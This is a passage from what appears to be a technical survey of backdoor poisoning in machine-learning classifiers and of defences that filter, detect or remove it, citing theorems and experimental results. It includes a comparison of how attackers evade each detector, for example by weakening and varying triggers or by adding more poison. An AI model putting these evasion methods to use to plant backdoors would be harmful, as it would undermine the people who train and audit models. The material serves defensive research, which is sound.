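This case favours the method because the digits are simple enough for a small network to become fairly robust, and the trigger was within the limit used in training. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, a similarly simple set of photographs. In their own experiments, how well a defence worked varied substantially with the data, the network and the attack.

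### When robust training helps the attacker

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) found in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* that adversarial training made deep networks easier to backdoor. They put a small sticker in the corner of 5% of the training images, all correctly labeled and from the target class. Their adversarial training covered small changes to every pixel. The table's last column gives the network's accuracy on test images with the most harmful small changes their search could find.

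| Images | Backdoor success, ordinary training | Backdoor success, robust training | Accuracy under small changes, robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 17.2% | 67.2% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.1% | 99.9% | 48.9% |
| ImageNet | 3.9% | 65.4% | 18.4% |

The increase also appeared with twice as many filters in each layer and with a different measure of the size of a change. On MNIST, robust training raised the success rate of a single-pixel trigger from 12% to 57%.

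These results do not contradict the theorem. The robust loss was above 50% on CIFAR-10 and above 80% on ImageNet, so a learner following Manoj and Blum's procedure would have rejected both networks. On MNIST, the robust loss on test images was only about 7%. If the search had covered the sticker, the sticker could have fooled the network on at most about 7% of the images from other classes. It fooled the network on 67%, so the search must not have covered it. A sticker can turn a black pixel white, while training allowed a pixel to change by only 0.3.

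The test cannot detect correctly labelled poison, because the true classifier fits it and so the minimum robust loss does not rise. The guarantee for an accepted classifier would still hold for triggers inside the family, since that half of the proof does not depend on the poisoned labels.

Weng and colleagues attribute the increase to the features that robust networks use. Robust training discourages reliance on fine details that small changes can erase. A sticker survives those changes and always appears with the target label, so the network relies on it more. The learner never puts the sticker on images from other classes, so this reliance causes no training errors. The paper was published at NeurIPS, whose meta-review favoured a narrower reading than a general trade-off, namely that robust models pick up triggers more readily when the poisoned images have the correct label.

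Later experiments confirm that the choice of family matters. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared several kinds of robust training on CIFAR-10. With correctly labelled sticker poison, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time after training against changes in pixel values of up to 12/255. At 16/255 its success fell to nearly zero, but accuracy on clean images dropped to about 70%. Weng and colleagues had measured 100% success at 16/255, though with ten times as much poison. Training against small movements of pixels worked better, cutting success to 3% with 84% clean accuracy. It did little against a different attack, which blends a faint picture into the whole image. Training against changes in pixel values of 4/255 cut that attack's success from 98% to under 5%.

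The theorem does not explain why this defence works, because moving pixels around does not add a sticker to an image. Gao and colleagues suggest that the movements distort the trigger in the poisoned images, which prevents the network from learning to rely on it. For owners who do not know the trigger, Gao and colleagues combined both kinds of training. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the average success rate of seven attacks from 97% to 2.4%, but also lowered clean accuracy from 94% to 82%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, clean accuracy fell from about 76% to 56%, and one blended trigger still worked 23% of the time.

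*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) also limits the claim in a summary of the literature, stating that making a model robust to certain kinds of attack may make it more vulnerable to backdoors.

Evidence conflicts on whether a search for small harmful changes to an image tends to find a backdoor. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) cites earlier evidence that such changes push clean images towards the backdoor's target class unusually often, and some defences use this as a warning sign. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) found no such preference when the search could aim for any wrong label, because most images were too far from the inputs that set off the backdoor for a small change to reach them. If that is right, robust training against small changes would rarely encounter the backdoor, and a low robust loss would be weak evidence that a network has none.

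## Removing poisoned examples and learning a robust classifier

An owner who has rejected a training set as poisoned can delete the poisoned examples and train on the rest, or find a training method that works despite the poison. Manoj and Blum prove that, under assumptions like those of their robust-loss test, one can use a program for either task to build a program for the other.

### Two problems and two theorems

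*Filtering* means deleting examples from the poisoned set so that minimizing the robust loss on the rest gives a classifier with low robust loss on new data. *Robust generalization* means producing such a classifier by any method. Robust loss covers the whole trigger family, so both problems require protection against every trigger in it, not just the one the attacker used.

Let $\alpha$ be the poison share and $\varepsilon$ the desired robust loss, which must be at most 1/10. Both theorems need about as many clean examples as the test does.

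- *Filtering gives robust generalization* (Theorem 17). Let $\alpha$ be at most 1/3. Suppose a filter keeps at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the clean examples, and some classifier in the hypothesis class has a robust loss of order $\varepsilon$ on the examples that remain. Minimizing the robust loss on those examples then gives a classifier whose robust loss on new data is also of order $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$.
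- *Robust generalization gives filtering* (Theorem 18). Let $\alpha$ be at most 1/6. Suppose a learner returns a classifier with robust loss at most $\varepsilon$ whenever the poison share is at most $2\alpha$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Then there is a filter for training sets with poison share $\alpha$, which works with probability at least $1-7\delta$.

The second theorem loses a factor of 2 in the fraction of poison tolerated. A learner that tolerates 20% poison yields a filter that handles 10%, and that filter yields a learner that tolerates only 10%. Manoj and Blum call this a limitation of their analysis, and it remains in Manoj's 2025 thesis.

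The first direction follows easily from running the filter and then minimizing the robust loss. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 2% and a third of the training set is poison. Even if the filter kept every poisoned example, about two thirds of the remaining examples would be clean, so a robust loss of 2% on all the remaining examples means at most about 3% on the clean ones. The deleted clean examples can add 2 percentage points, and the difference between the sample and new data can add another 2, so the robust loss on new data is at most about 7%.

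The filter must keep most of the clean examples because it could otherwise make a bad classifier look good by deleting the examples that the classifier gets wrong. For example, if the filter deleted every email labelled "spam", a classifier that calls everything "not spam" would have zero robust loss on the rest but would let all spam through. The learner can check whether the robust loss on the remaining examples is low, but cannot directly check how many clean examples the filter has deleted.

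### Turning a robust learner into a filter

The other direction starts with a robust learner and uses it to find the poison. Manoj and Blum's procedure has five steps:

1. Minimize the robust loss on the whole training set. If the minimum is already of order $\varepsilon$, return the set unchanged.
2. Split the set at random into two equal halves.
3. Run the robust learner on each half separately.
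4. Apply each classifier to the half it was not trained on, and mark every example whose label differs from the classifier's answer.
5. Delete the marked examples and return the rest, ready for robust training.

Marking works because poisoned emails have false labels. A classifier that is robust to the hidden mark classifies a poisoned email as spam, which disagrees with the email's label. On a clean email, its prediction differs from the label only when it makes an ordinary mistake.

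The split keeps the classifier from being used to check examples it was trained on. A robust learner might return a classifier that handles new triggered mail correctly but has memorized the labels of the poisoned emails in its training set, so it would mark none of them. The poisoned emails in the other half are new to it, and in Manoj and Blum's setting they are random draws from triggered mail, so it classifies nearly all of them correctly.

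Suppose the training set has 60,000 examples, of which 10% are poisoned, and each classifier errs on 2% of new clean examples and 2% of new triggered ones. Each half has about 3,000 poisoned and 27,000 clean examples. The classifier from the other half misses about 60 of the poisoned ones and wrongly marks about 540 of the clean ones. For both halves together, the result is:

| | Clean | Poisoned | Poison share |
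|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 54,000 | 6,000 | 10% |
| Deleted | 1,080 | 5,880 | 84% |
| Remaining | 52,920 | 120 | 0.2% |

The robust learner must tolerate the poison in each half. Even if all 6,000 poisoned examples landed in the same half, they would make up 20% of it, which is the $2\alpha$ that Theorem 18 assumes the learner can tolerate. With a random split, the number in each half is almost always within about 110 of 3,000, which keeps the poison share between 9.6% and 10.4%. For a training set of this size, a learner that tolerates 11% rather than 20% would therefore be enough.

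The proof also requires enough poisoned examples for their number to be predictable, about 150 when $\varepsilon$ is 2% and $\delta$ is 1%. With fewer poisoned examples, the true classifier's robust loss on the whole set is so low that the procedure stops at step 1.

The figure of 120 survivors depends on how the classifier's errors are split between the classes, because a robust loss of 2% is an average over both. If the classes are equally common and all the errors fall on the class the attacker targets, the classifier is wrong on 4% of that class, and about 240 poisoned examples survive. The published proof applies the average directly to the poisoned examples. But Manoj and Blum allow a class to make up as little as 1/50 of the data, and a classifier with a robust loss of 2% could then fail on that whole class and mark none of the poisoned examples. The theorem's constants therefore have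 to grow when the targeted class is rare.

### What the deletions do to the clean data

The 1,080 deleted clean examples are the ones that the classifiers got wrong, not a random sample, so the remaining data are slightly easier than ordinary mail, and uniform convergence does not apply to them directly. Manoj and Blum solve this by counting errors, which shows that deleting a share $c$ of the clean examples changes any classifier's robust loss on them by at most $c$. For example, suppose a classifier makes robust errors on 2,700 of the 54,000 clean examples, or 5%. After the deletions, it makes between 1,620 and 2,700 errors on 52,920 examples, so its robust loss is between 3.1% and 5.1%.

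This argument guarantees only average accuracy. Suppose legitimate legal notices that look like spam make up 1% of all mail, and both classifiers get them wrong. The filter then deletes all of them, so a classifier trained on the remaining mail has no examples of such notices.

Manoj and Blum add up the losses from the surviving poison, the deletions and the finite sample, and bound the final classifier's robust loss by $6.5\varepsilon$, or 13% in this example. The two classifiers from step 3 already had a robust loss of 2%, so retraining does not improve the guarantee. The owner does gain a nearly clean training set, and a list of 6,960 suspicious examples to inspect instead of all 60,000.

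The filtered set is not safe for ordinary training. If the hypothesis class has spare capacity, ERM can fit the clean data and all 120 remaining poisoned examples. The attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. The earlier bounds on that number do not apply exactly, because the remaining examples are an unusual selection of triggered inputs, but they may be enough to plant the backdoor again. Manoj and Blum's definition of filtering therefore requires the learner to minimize robust loss afterwards.

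If the robust learner always returns a classifier from the hypothesis class, a simpler filter gives a better bound. The owner trains on the whole set and deletes every example on which the resulting classifier makes a robust error. That classifier has zero robust loss on the remaining examples, so minimizing the robust loss on them gives a new classifier that also has zero robust loss there. Among the clean training examples, the new classifier can make robust errors only on deleted ones. By uniform convergence, the deleted clean examples make up at most a share $2\varepsilon$ of the clean data, so the robust loss on new data is at most $3\varepsilon$, or 6% instead of 13%. Without a split, the factor of 2 disappears. A learner that may return classifiers from outside the class still needs the split, because uniform convergence does not cover them.

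### Does a robust learner have to find the poison?

Manoj and Blum conclude that designing a filter is statistically necessary and sufficient for learning a classifier that resists backdoors. Their theorems show that anyone who can learn such a classifier could also find most of the poisoned examples, but this doesn't mean an owner must find them before training, since the robust learner may work in some other way.

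In fact, minimizing the robust loss on the whole poisoned set can be enough. This follows from the earlier count of robust errors on a poisoned training set. With two equally common classes, a classifier with robust loss $r$ on new data can fit at most about a share $2r$ of a large batch of poison. Its robust loss on the training set is therefore at least about

$$(1-\alpha)\,r+\alpha(1-2r)\;=\;\alpha+(1-3\alpha)\,r .$$

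The true classifier's loss is $\alpha$. If less than a third of the set is poisoned, every classifier with a substantial $r$ has a higher loss, so the classifier with the lowest loss is robust. With 10% poison, for example, if triggers can fool a classifier on 20% of new data, its training loss is at least 24%, compared with 10% for the true classifier. This agrees with the trial on handwritten digits, where the backdoor rarely worked after robust training.

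This learner doesn't delete any training examples, but its classifier predicts a different label for nearly all the poisoned ones, so the owner can use these mismatches to find the poison afterwards. In this setting, the owner doesn't need to find the poison before learning a robust classifier.

The equivalence also implies that if no program can filter a certain kind of poison, no program can learn a classifier that resists the whole trigger family, up to the factor of 2. This does not rule out learning a classifier that resists only the attacker's actual trigger, which would be enough to stop the attack.

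### When the computation is feasible

The two theorems concern the number of examples, not computing time, and neither provides a filter or a robust learner. Turning an efficient filter into an efficient robust learner also requires an efficient way to minimize the robust loss on the filtered set. For linear classifiers with limited shifts, Manoj and Blum rely on a result from *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (Montasser, Goel and colleagues, 2020).

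That result assumes that some linear classifier has zero robust loss on the training set. The weight vectors of these classifiers form a convex set, since the average of two of them also classifies every shifted example correctly. The program proposes a weight vector and searches for a shifted example that the vector misclassifies. Each error rules out a large part of the remaining candidates, and the number of rounds grows only polynomially with the number of features. The method also works for other changes to the input, including rotations of an image, as long as a program can efficiently find the changes that cause errors.

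This case no longer applies if even a few poisoned examples survive the filter. In the example with 60,000 training examples, the 120 survivors have false labels, so the true classifier no longer fits the filtered set perfectly. Montasser and colleagues also give an efficient method for labels that are wrong at random, with the same probability for every example. The surviving poison doesn't meet this condition, because it all comes from one class and has the same wrong label, and the general problem is intractable. For linear classifiers, an efficient filter would therefore be enough if it removed all the poison, but might not be if it removed only 98%. Manoj and Blum suggest that the most important open problem may be to find a learning problem that has both an efficient filter and an efficient method of robust training.

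### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An owner who receives a finished model has no training set to filter, and an attacker can use cryptography to hide a backdoor in the model that can't be detected efficiently. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024; STOC 2025) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that the owner can sometimes remove such a backdoor without detecting it.

This defense assumes that the model is accurate on average, which the owner can check with a small labelled sample. The attacker may have chosen the model's answers on the inputs it gets wrong. For an input that the attacker may have picked, the owner runs the model on random inputs, where it is usually right, and works out the answer from those results instead of running the model on the original input directly.

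Suppose the true labels are numbers that depend linearly on the input, and clean inputs are spread evenly over a convex region. To find the label of an input $x^*$, the owner draws two random points on a line with $x^*$, in such a way that each point, taken alone, looks like an ordinary clean input. Suppose the points are at distances 4 and 6 from $x^*$ in the same direction, and the model outputs 11 and 15. The label rises by 2 per unit of distance, so the label at $x^*$ is $11 - 4 \times 2 = 3$. This result is the same even if the attacker has made the model output 100 at $x^*$, because the owner never queries the model there. The owner repeats the procedure with new points and takes the median, so a few corrupted outputs do no harm.

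This method needs no labelled examples beyond the accuracy check, and the number of questions does not grow with the number of features $n$, but it magnifies small errors. If the two answers are 11.1 and 14.9, each is off by 0.1, but the estimate at $x^*$ is 3.5 instead of 3. In general, the error grows by a factor of order $n$. For 100 features, the theorem guarantees an answer within 1 of the correct value only if the suspect model is accurate to within 1/2,000 on most inputs. The attacker can still choose where the answer falls within that margin. When the noise in the true labels is harmless, Goldwasser and colleagues use some clean labelled examples to reduce the margin and remove any systematic bias. They also extend the basic method to polynomials.

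For yes-or-no features, the owner can rebuild the whole classifier. Any function of such features is a weighted sum of parity functions. Suppose every nonzero weight in the true function has absolute value at least $\tau$. If the suspect model is accurate enough, the attacker can have shifted each weight by at most $\tau/3$. In the suspect model, the parities that the true function uses then have weights of absolute value at least $2\tau/3$, and all others have at most $\tau/3$. A standard algorithm finds the parities with large weights by querying the model. The owner then estimates their true weights from clean labelled examples and discards the suspect model.

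The result is almost the same whichever accurate model the attacker supplied, which is how Goldwasser and colleagues define security. The new classifier may still make mistakes, but the attacker has almost no influence on where they occur. Manoj and Blum require more in one respect, because their classifier must resist nearly every use of every trigger in the family.

The two results are compatible because the owner of a poisoned training set has information that the owner of a finished model lacks. The training set contains triggered inputs with false labels, and a robust classifier exposes them by predicting different labels. A finished model comes without triggered inputs, so even an owner who also has a clean replacement may never find an input that activates the backdoor. If that owner later obtained some triggered inputs, comparing the two models' answers on them could reveal the backdoor.

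Whether a backdoor can be removed without first detecting it depends on the structure of the true labels. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the labels follow no pattern, querying the suspect model is no better than collecting a similar number of new labelled examples. If the labels do have structure, removal may still require a very accurate suspect model. They can clean up classifiers equivalent to a decision tree whose depth is the logarithm of the number of features, which researchers believe no efficient algorithm can learn from random examples alone. But with 100 features, the theorem covers only suspect models that make at most about 3 errors per million inputs.

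Their theorems also assume that clean inputs are spread evenly over all possible inputs, which leaves no unused directions. The spam backdoor in Manoj and Blum's original example relies on a hidden mark that clean mail never carries. This violates the assumption, so the theorems do not cover that example.

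## Telling poison from data when the trigger is unknown

Manoj and Blum's robust-loss test assumes that the learner knows the trigger family and knows that none of its triggers changes an input's true label. A learner without this knowledge needs some other assumption to tell poisoned examples from clean ones, because the training set alone may not be enough to distinguish them.

### One training set with two possible histories

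Suppose a spam filter's training set includes 200 emails that advertise garden tools. All of them have the same unusual footer and are labeled "not spam", while every other advertisement is labeled "spam". A garden shop may have sent these emails to subscribers, in which case the labels are right. Or an attacker may have written them, added the footer as a trigger and labeled them falsely. The training set is the same in both cases, so a program that checks only this data for poison has to give the same answer in both and is wrong in one of them.

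The two histories differ only in the true classifier, and a hypothesis class with spare capacity for this footer contains both possible classifiers. An owner who knew that the footer never changes an email's true label could rule out the first history.

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. A network trained on these pictures tended to classify pictures of other things as cats when they included a hat. They argue that it is unclear why a detector should flag the altered pictures, since a cat in a hat is a plausible photograph with a correct label.

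A model can have triggers that no attacker planted. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball". *EX-RAY* (2021) describes a 25-by-25-pixel patch of junco features, such as the eyes and beak, that made a clean ImageNet model misclassify 78% of hummingbird pictures. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence must rely on an assumption, stated or not, about the clean data or the attack.

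### Detection as a hypothesis test

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove a limit of this kind. Let $P$ be the distribution of clean labeled examples and $Q$ the distribution of poisoned ones. A fair coin flip decides whether all $N$ training examples come from $P$ or each comes from $Q$ with probability $\alpha$ and from $P$ otherwise. The detector must determine which case occurred, and its risk is the probability that it is wrong, which is 1/2 for a random guess. A detector has error $e$ if its risk is at most $e$ for every pair $(P,Q)$ in a fixed set.

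If $P$ and $Q$ were the same, there would be nothing to detect, so Pichler and colleagues consider only pairs whose total variation distance is at least $1-\beta$. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities $P$ and $Q$ assign to the same event. With $\beta=0.001$, poisoned examples nearly always have some property that clean ones almost never have, but the detector is not given this property.

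How well a detector can do depends on what it has to work with:

- the trained model and some extra clean examples
- the training set and some extra clean examples
- the training set and complete knowledge of $P$
- the training set and complete knowledge of both $P$ and $Q$

A detector further down the list can always do at least as well as one higher up. The theorem concerns a detector that knows $P$ but not $Q$. If there are infinitely many possible examples and $\beta$ is above zero, no such detector can guarantee a risk below 1/2. If there are $K$ possible examples, with $K$ large, guaranteeing an error of $e$ requires a training set of at least about

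$$N\;\approx\;\sqrt{\beta K\ln\frac{1}{2e}} .$$

A small case shows how the proof works. Suppose clean examples are whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000, all equally likely. The attacker secretly picks 1,000 of them at random and draws every training example from those, so $\beta=0.001$. In a poisoned training set of ten examples, the chance that a number repeats is about 4%. If no number repeats, the set is ten different random numbers, exactly like a clean one. So a detector is right at most about 52% of the time, averaged over the attacker's possible picks. With 100 examples, a repeat is almost certain in the poisoned set but has only a 0.5% chance in a clean one, so looking for repeats works well.

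Images would repeat only in datasets far too large to collect. With $e=0.1$ and $\beta=0.001$, Pichler and colleagues calculate that a detector needs at least $10^{3697}$ training images for CIFAR-10, and $10^{116}$ for handwritten digits in pure black and white. For tabular data, it needs about 100,000 rows of heart-disease records, but only about ten rows of iris measurements. Extra clean examples do not lower these numbers, because the detector already knows $P$.

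The attack in the proof would be useless to a real attacker, because its poisoned images are a random selection with nothing in common, so a network could not learn to recognise new ones. The theorem rules out a detector that works against every possible $Q$, but it leaves open whether one could work against every backdoor that a network can learn.

Pichler and colleagues also give an example with a working backdoor. Clean points form two clouds, around $(1,1)$ with label $+1$ and around $(-1,-1)$ with label $-1$, and the true label is the sign of the sum of the two features. The detector projects the data onto one direction and checks whether the resulting distribution is typical of clean data. Suppose it multiplies the first feature by the label, which gives values around 1 for clean points. An attacker who knows this can move points from $(1,1)$ to $(-1,3)$ and label them $-1$. The features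 still sum to 2, so the label is false, but the first feature times the label is still 1. The second feature times the label is $-3$ instead of 1, but this detector doesn't check it. Whichever direction the detector uses, the attacker can find a trigger it misses. When Pichler and colleagues ran the attack, the detector missed it even though each of 150 examples had a 50% chance of being poisoned.

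### Knowing enough about clean data

The theorem does not apply when $\beta$ is zero, that is, when poisoned examples never look like clean ones. A detector that knows $P$ can then treat any example that $P$ never produces as proof of poisoning. In Manoj and Blum's attacks, $\beta$ is zero because clean data falls in the triggered set with probability zero.

A real owner has only samples from $P$, but the argument about repeats extends to that case. Suppose clean examples come from a secret half of a huge set of possible inputs, and poisoned examples from the other half. As long as no input appears twice, the owner can't use the clean samples to tell which half a new input belongs to. Even perfect separation therefore doesn't help an owner who assumes nothing about the structure of the clean data.

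When few examples are possible, an owner who knows $P$ can simply compare frequencies. Pichler and colleagues' detector measures the total variation distance between the training set and $P$, and reports poison if it is at least $\alpha(1-\beta)/2$. They prove that its error is at most $e$ if

$$e\;>\;2K\exp\!\Big(-\frac{2N\alpha^2(1-\beta)^2}{K^2}\Big).$$

If emails have three yes-or-no features and a label, $K=16$. With 10% poison, $\beta=0.5$ and $e=0.05$, about 331,000 emails are enough. With ten features, the same formula gives about 9.5 billion.

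For larger problems, Pichler and colleagues treat a whole training set as one input and connect backdoor detection to *out-of-distribution detection*, which means recognising inputs that do not come from the clean distribution. Out-of-distribution detection is learnable if some method, given enough clean samples, gets arbitrarily close to the best possible detector for all allowed pairs $(P,Q)$ at once. They prove that it is learnable exactly when an owner with enough clean samples can detect poison almost as well as someone who knows both $P$ and $Q$.

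This condition is strong because clean samples contain no information about the attacker, so for each $P$ a single detector has to be nearly optimal against every allowed $Q$. The owner can meet the condition only by restricting the allowed pairs $(P, Q)$, which again means assuming something about the data or the attack.

### Assuming that poisoned examples form a separate group

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) assume that ordinary training leads a network to separate poisoned images from clean ones. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, its feature vector, before assigning a label. If the trigger decides the label of a poisoned image, training should give the trigger a large effect on this vector. The feature vectors of images labelled "bird" should then form two groups, one for real birds and one for mislabelled planes with the trigger.

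Let $\alpha$ be the share of poison among the examples with one label, and suppose each group has variance at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction. The condition for detection is that the means of the two groups satisfy

$$\|\mu_{\text{clean}}-\mu_{\text{poison}}\|^2\;\geq\;\frac{6\sigma^2}{\alpha}.$$

Tran and colleagues measure how far each example lies from the overall mean along the direction in which this label's feature vectors vary most. They show that some cutoff on this distance leaves less than a share $\alpha$ of the clean examples beyond it and less than a share $\alpha$ of the poisoned examples within it.

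With $\sigma=1$ and 5% poison, the means must be about 11 apart. This gap adds $0.05\cdot0.95\cdot11^2\approx5.7$ to the variance along the line between the means. No other source adds more than 1, so the direction of greatest variance lies close to that line. Along the line, the clean group is centred about 0.55 from the overall mean and the poison about 10.45. Rarer poison adds less variance, so the means must be farther apart, about 24 at 1% poison.

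Tran and colleagues did not try to find the best constant, and their proof also drops a factor of $1-2\alpha$. With the factor restored, the constant 6 is large enough for poison shares up to about 5%, but a 10% share requires a constant of about 7.4.

The filter has four steps:

1. Train a network on the whole training set.
2. For each label, compute the feature vectors, subtract their mean and find the direction of greatest variance.
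3. Give each example a score equal to the square of its component along that direction, and delete the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples the owner expects.
4. Train a new network on the rest.

Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class of CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. In the main results, the backdoor worked on 74% to 99.9% of triggered images before filtering. After filtering, the rate was within about one percentage point of a clean network's. The filter missed the most poison in the weakest attack, which had worked 74% of the time. There, 57 of 250 poisoned images survived, too few to plant the backdoor again. No poisoned images survived in attacks with a success rate above 95%. The method failed on raw pixels because ordinary images vary too much.

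Attackers have since found ways to keep poisoned and clean images from forming separate groups. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), 100 of 800 images were poisoned. The filter could delete 135 images, but for most pairs of classes it found none of the poisoned ones. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack designed to prevent this separation. Some images with the trigger keep their correct labels, so the network cannot rely on the trigger alone and has to combine it with the rest of the image. Different training images carry different, weakened parts of the trigger, which spreads out the poisoned images' representations in the network. At test time the attacker uses the full trigger, which is strong enough to activate the backdoor.

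Researchers still work on the spectral signature method. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), for instance, applies it to models of computer code.

### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues looked for an assumption that an attacker could not violate without weakening the attack. They call any yes-or-no property of an input a feature, such as "has cat ears" or "has a red square in the corner". Let $g(k)$ be a model's average score on examples with the feature when exactly $k$ other examples with it are in the training set. The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more:

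$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k).$$

A feature is strong if one more training example containing it changes the model a lot. For instance, one more picture of a rare dog breed helps a model recognise that breed, while one more picture with grass in it changes little. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is stronger, by some margin, than every other feature that appears in the same number of examples. If a natural feature were stronger, they argue, it would make a better backdoor than the attacker's trigger, and a detector would have no basis for flagging the trigger instead. This is a reasonable way to define the task, but when the assumption fails, a filter could remove the examples with the natural feature and leave those with the attacker's trigger.

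To measure strength, they trained 100,000 small networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and estimated from the results how much each training example raises the score on every other example. Poisoned examples raise one another's scores because each teaches the network the same link between trigger and label. The method therefore looks for the group of examples with the largest total effect on its own members, compared with the effect of the remaining data. Finding the best group exactly is NP-hard, so the method starts from random groups and swaps examples in and out as long as this improves the total. It then deletes the 10% of training examples that appear most often in the resulting groups.

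The best group is provably the exact set of examples with the trigger if the trigger is stronger than every other feature by more than $2pC\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,n^{1/4}$. Here $p$ is the number of examples with the trigger, $n$ the size of the training set, $\varepsilon$ the error of the estimated effects and $C$ a constant. For 750 poisoned images among 50,000, the required margin is about $22{,}000\,C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so the estimates would have to be extremely accurate. The actual margin is also likely to be small, because any group of examples counts as a feature, and a group that swaps a single poisoned image for a clean one is nearly as strong as the real trigger.

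The experiments support the method better than the theorem does. The table shows the percentage of triggered test images that the network classified correctly after each defence, in five of the eight settings. The undefended networks correctly classified about 87% of test images without a trigger.

| Labels of the poison | Poison share | No defence | Spectral signatures | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
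| False | 1.5% | 20 | 31 | 85 |
| False | 5% | 13 | 14 | 83 |
| Correct | 1.5% | 76 | 85 | 84 |
| Correct | 5% | 42 | 86 | 85 |
| Correct, trigger the only change | 10% | 52 | 72 | 85 |

The strongest-feature method restored the accuracy in every setting but lowered accuracy on clean images by two to three percentage points. Khaddaj and colleagues' own implementation of spectral signatures did badly on mislabelled poison, although Tran and colleagues had removed almost all such poison with the same method. A third defence assumes that training on poisoned examples does not improve a network's performance on clean ones. It avoids the strongest-feature method's need to train 100,000 networks, and it beat that method in six of the eight settings. It did worse in the other two, where the poison was correctly labelled.

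With 5% mislabelled poison, the method failed at first. Each network was trained on 50% of the data, and half of the poison was already enough to plant the backdoor. Adding one more poisoned image had no effect, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training the networks on 30% of the data solved the problem. So an attacker can hide from this method by adding more poison, unless the owner also tries smaller subsets.

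Both this method and spectral signatures delete a fixed number of examples even from a clean training set, so neither determines whether an attack took place. Pichler and colleagues similarly criticise the field for testing most defences only on backdoored models, which leaves their rate of false alarms on clean models unknown.

### Assuming that triggered predictions survive noise

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, present a detector with a certificate, a proved condition under which it should find a poisoned example. They train a network on the suspect data, then add random noise to each example three times and record how much the network's predicted probabilities change on average. A trigger is built to work reliably, so they expect the predictions for poisoned examples to change less. The detector flags an example if its predictions change less than those for about 95% of a set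 of examples known to be clean.

The certificate applies when the trigger $\delta$ is long enough:

$$\|\delta\|\;\geq\;\sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(p-\zeta)-\Phi^{-1}(q)\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the noise level, $p$ is the probability that the network gives the target label to the triggered input, and $q$ is an upper bound on the probability that the untriggered input gets this label under noise. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and $\zeta$ is an upper bound on the change in the predictions. Lin and colleagues use the detection threshold for $\zeta$, and they assume that noise makes the target label less likely for a triggered input.

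The published proof shows that if a triggered example's predictions change by at most $\zeta$, the trigger must be at least this long. The certificate needs the converse, that a trigger this long leads to a small change, and the proof does not show it. Suppose a trigger adds 10 to a feature that the network ignores, and 1 to a feature that sets off the backdoor only between 0.9 and 1.1. With $\sigma=1$ and $\zeta=0.05$, the formula requires a length of about 3.3, and this trigger is about 10 long. But noise pushes the second feature out of its range 92% of the time, so the predictions change a great deal and the detector misses the example. The proof does establish that the detector is sure to miss any trigger shorter than the formula's length.

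The bound on false alarms has a sounder proof. If the known clean examples and the inspected ones are interchangeable, the detector flags on average at most $0.05+1/(n+1)$ of clean examples, or 6% with $n=100$. In the experiments the rate reached 31%, probably because the network was trained on the inspected examples but not on the known clean ones, so the two are not interchangeable.

The method works well empirically. Lin and colleagues tested ten attacks on a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class was twice the size of the smallest. Their detector caught between 87% and 97% of the poison, with false-alarm rates of 3% to 25%. It caught about 87% in both versions of Qi and colleagues' attack, compared with 12% and 16% for spectral signatures. When the largest class was 100 times the size of the smallest, detection ranged from 52% to 100%. Attacks designed against the detector were harder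 to catch. For one that used weak triggers and 10% poison, detection fell from 99.7% with equal class sizes to 46.5% when the largest class was 200 times the size of the smallest.

### Comparing the assumptions

| Detector | Assumption | Proved guarantee | How an attacker can get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency test (Pichler and colleagues) | The owner knows the clean distribution, few examples are possible, and poison differs clearly from clean data | Error at most $e$ with enough training data | Use poison that is closer to clean data |
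| Spectral signatures (Tran and colleagues) | Clean and poisoned feature vectors have widely separated means | A cutoff that misplaces less than a share $\alpha$ of each group | Keep some correct labels; vary and weaken the trigger |
| Strongest feature (Khaddaj and colleagues) | One more triggered example matters more than one more example of any other feature | Exact recovery, if the estimated effects are accurate enough and the search finds the best group | Add so much poison that one more example has no effect |
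| Noise test (Lin and colleagues) | Noise changes predictions less on poisoned examples than on clean ones | A limit on false alarms, but none on missed poison | Use a weak trigger, or one that noise disrupts |

An owner can also leave the poison in place and limit its effect. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, train on random subsets of the data with added noise, and certify that no attack within a stated budget could have changed a given prediction. The budget covers the number of corrupted examples, the size of the changes to them and the size of the change at test time, so the owner has to assume these limits but not a particular trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that an earlier certified method, which combines models trained on separate parts of the data, stays accurate only when the budget is small,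 because many features that a network needs appear in just a few training examples, as poison does.

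## Refusing to predict where clean data cannot settle the label

The 200 garden-tool advertisements labelled "not spam" could have come from an honest shop or from an attacker, and the training set alone does not show which. A filter can leave new emails of this kind unlabelled, pass them to a person, and label the rest as usual.

### Certifying one prediction at a time

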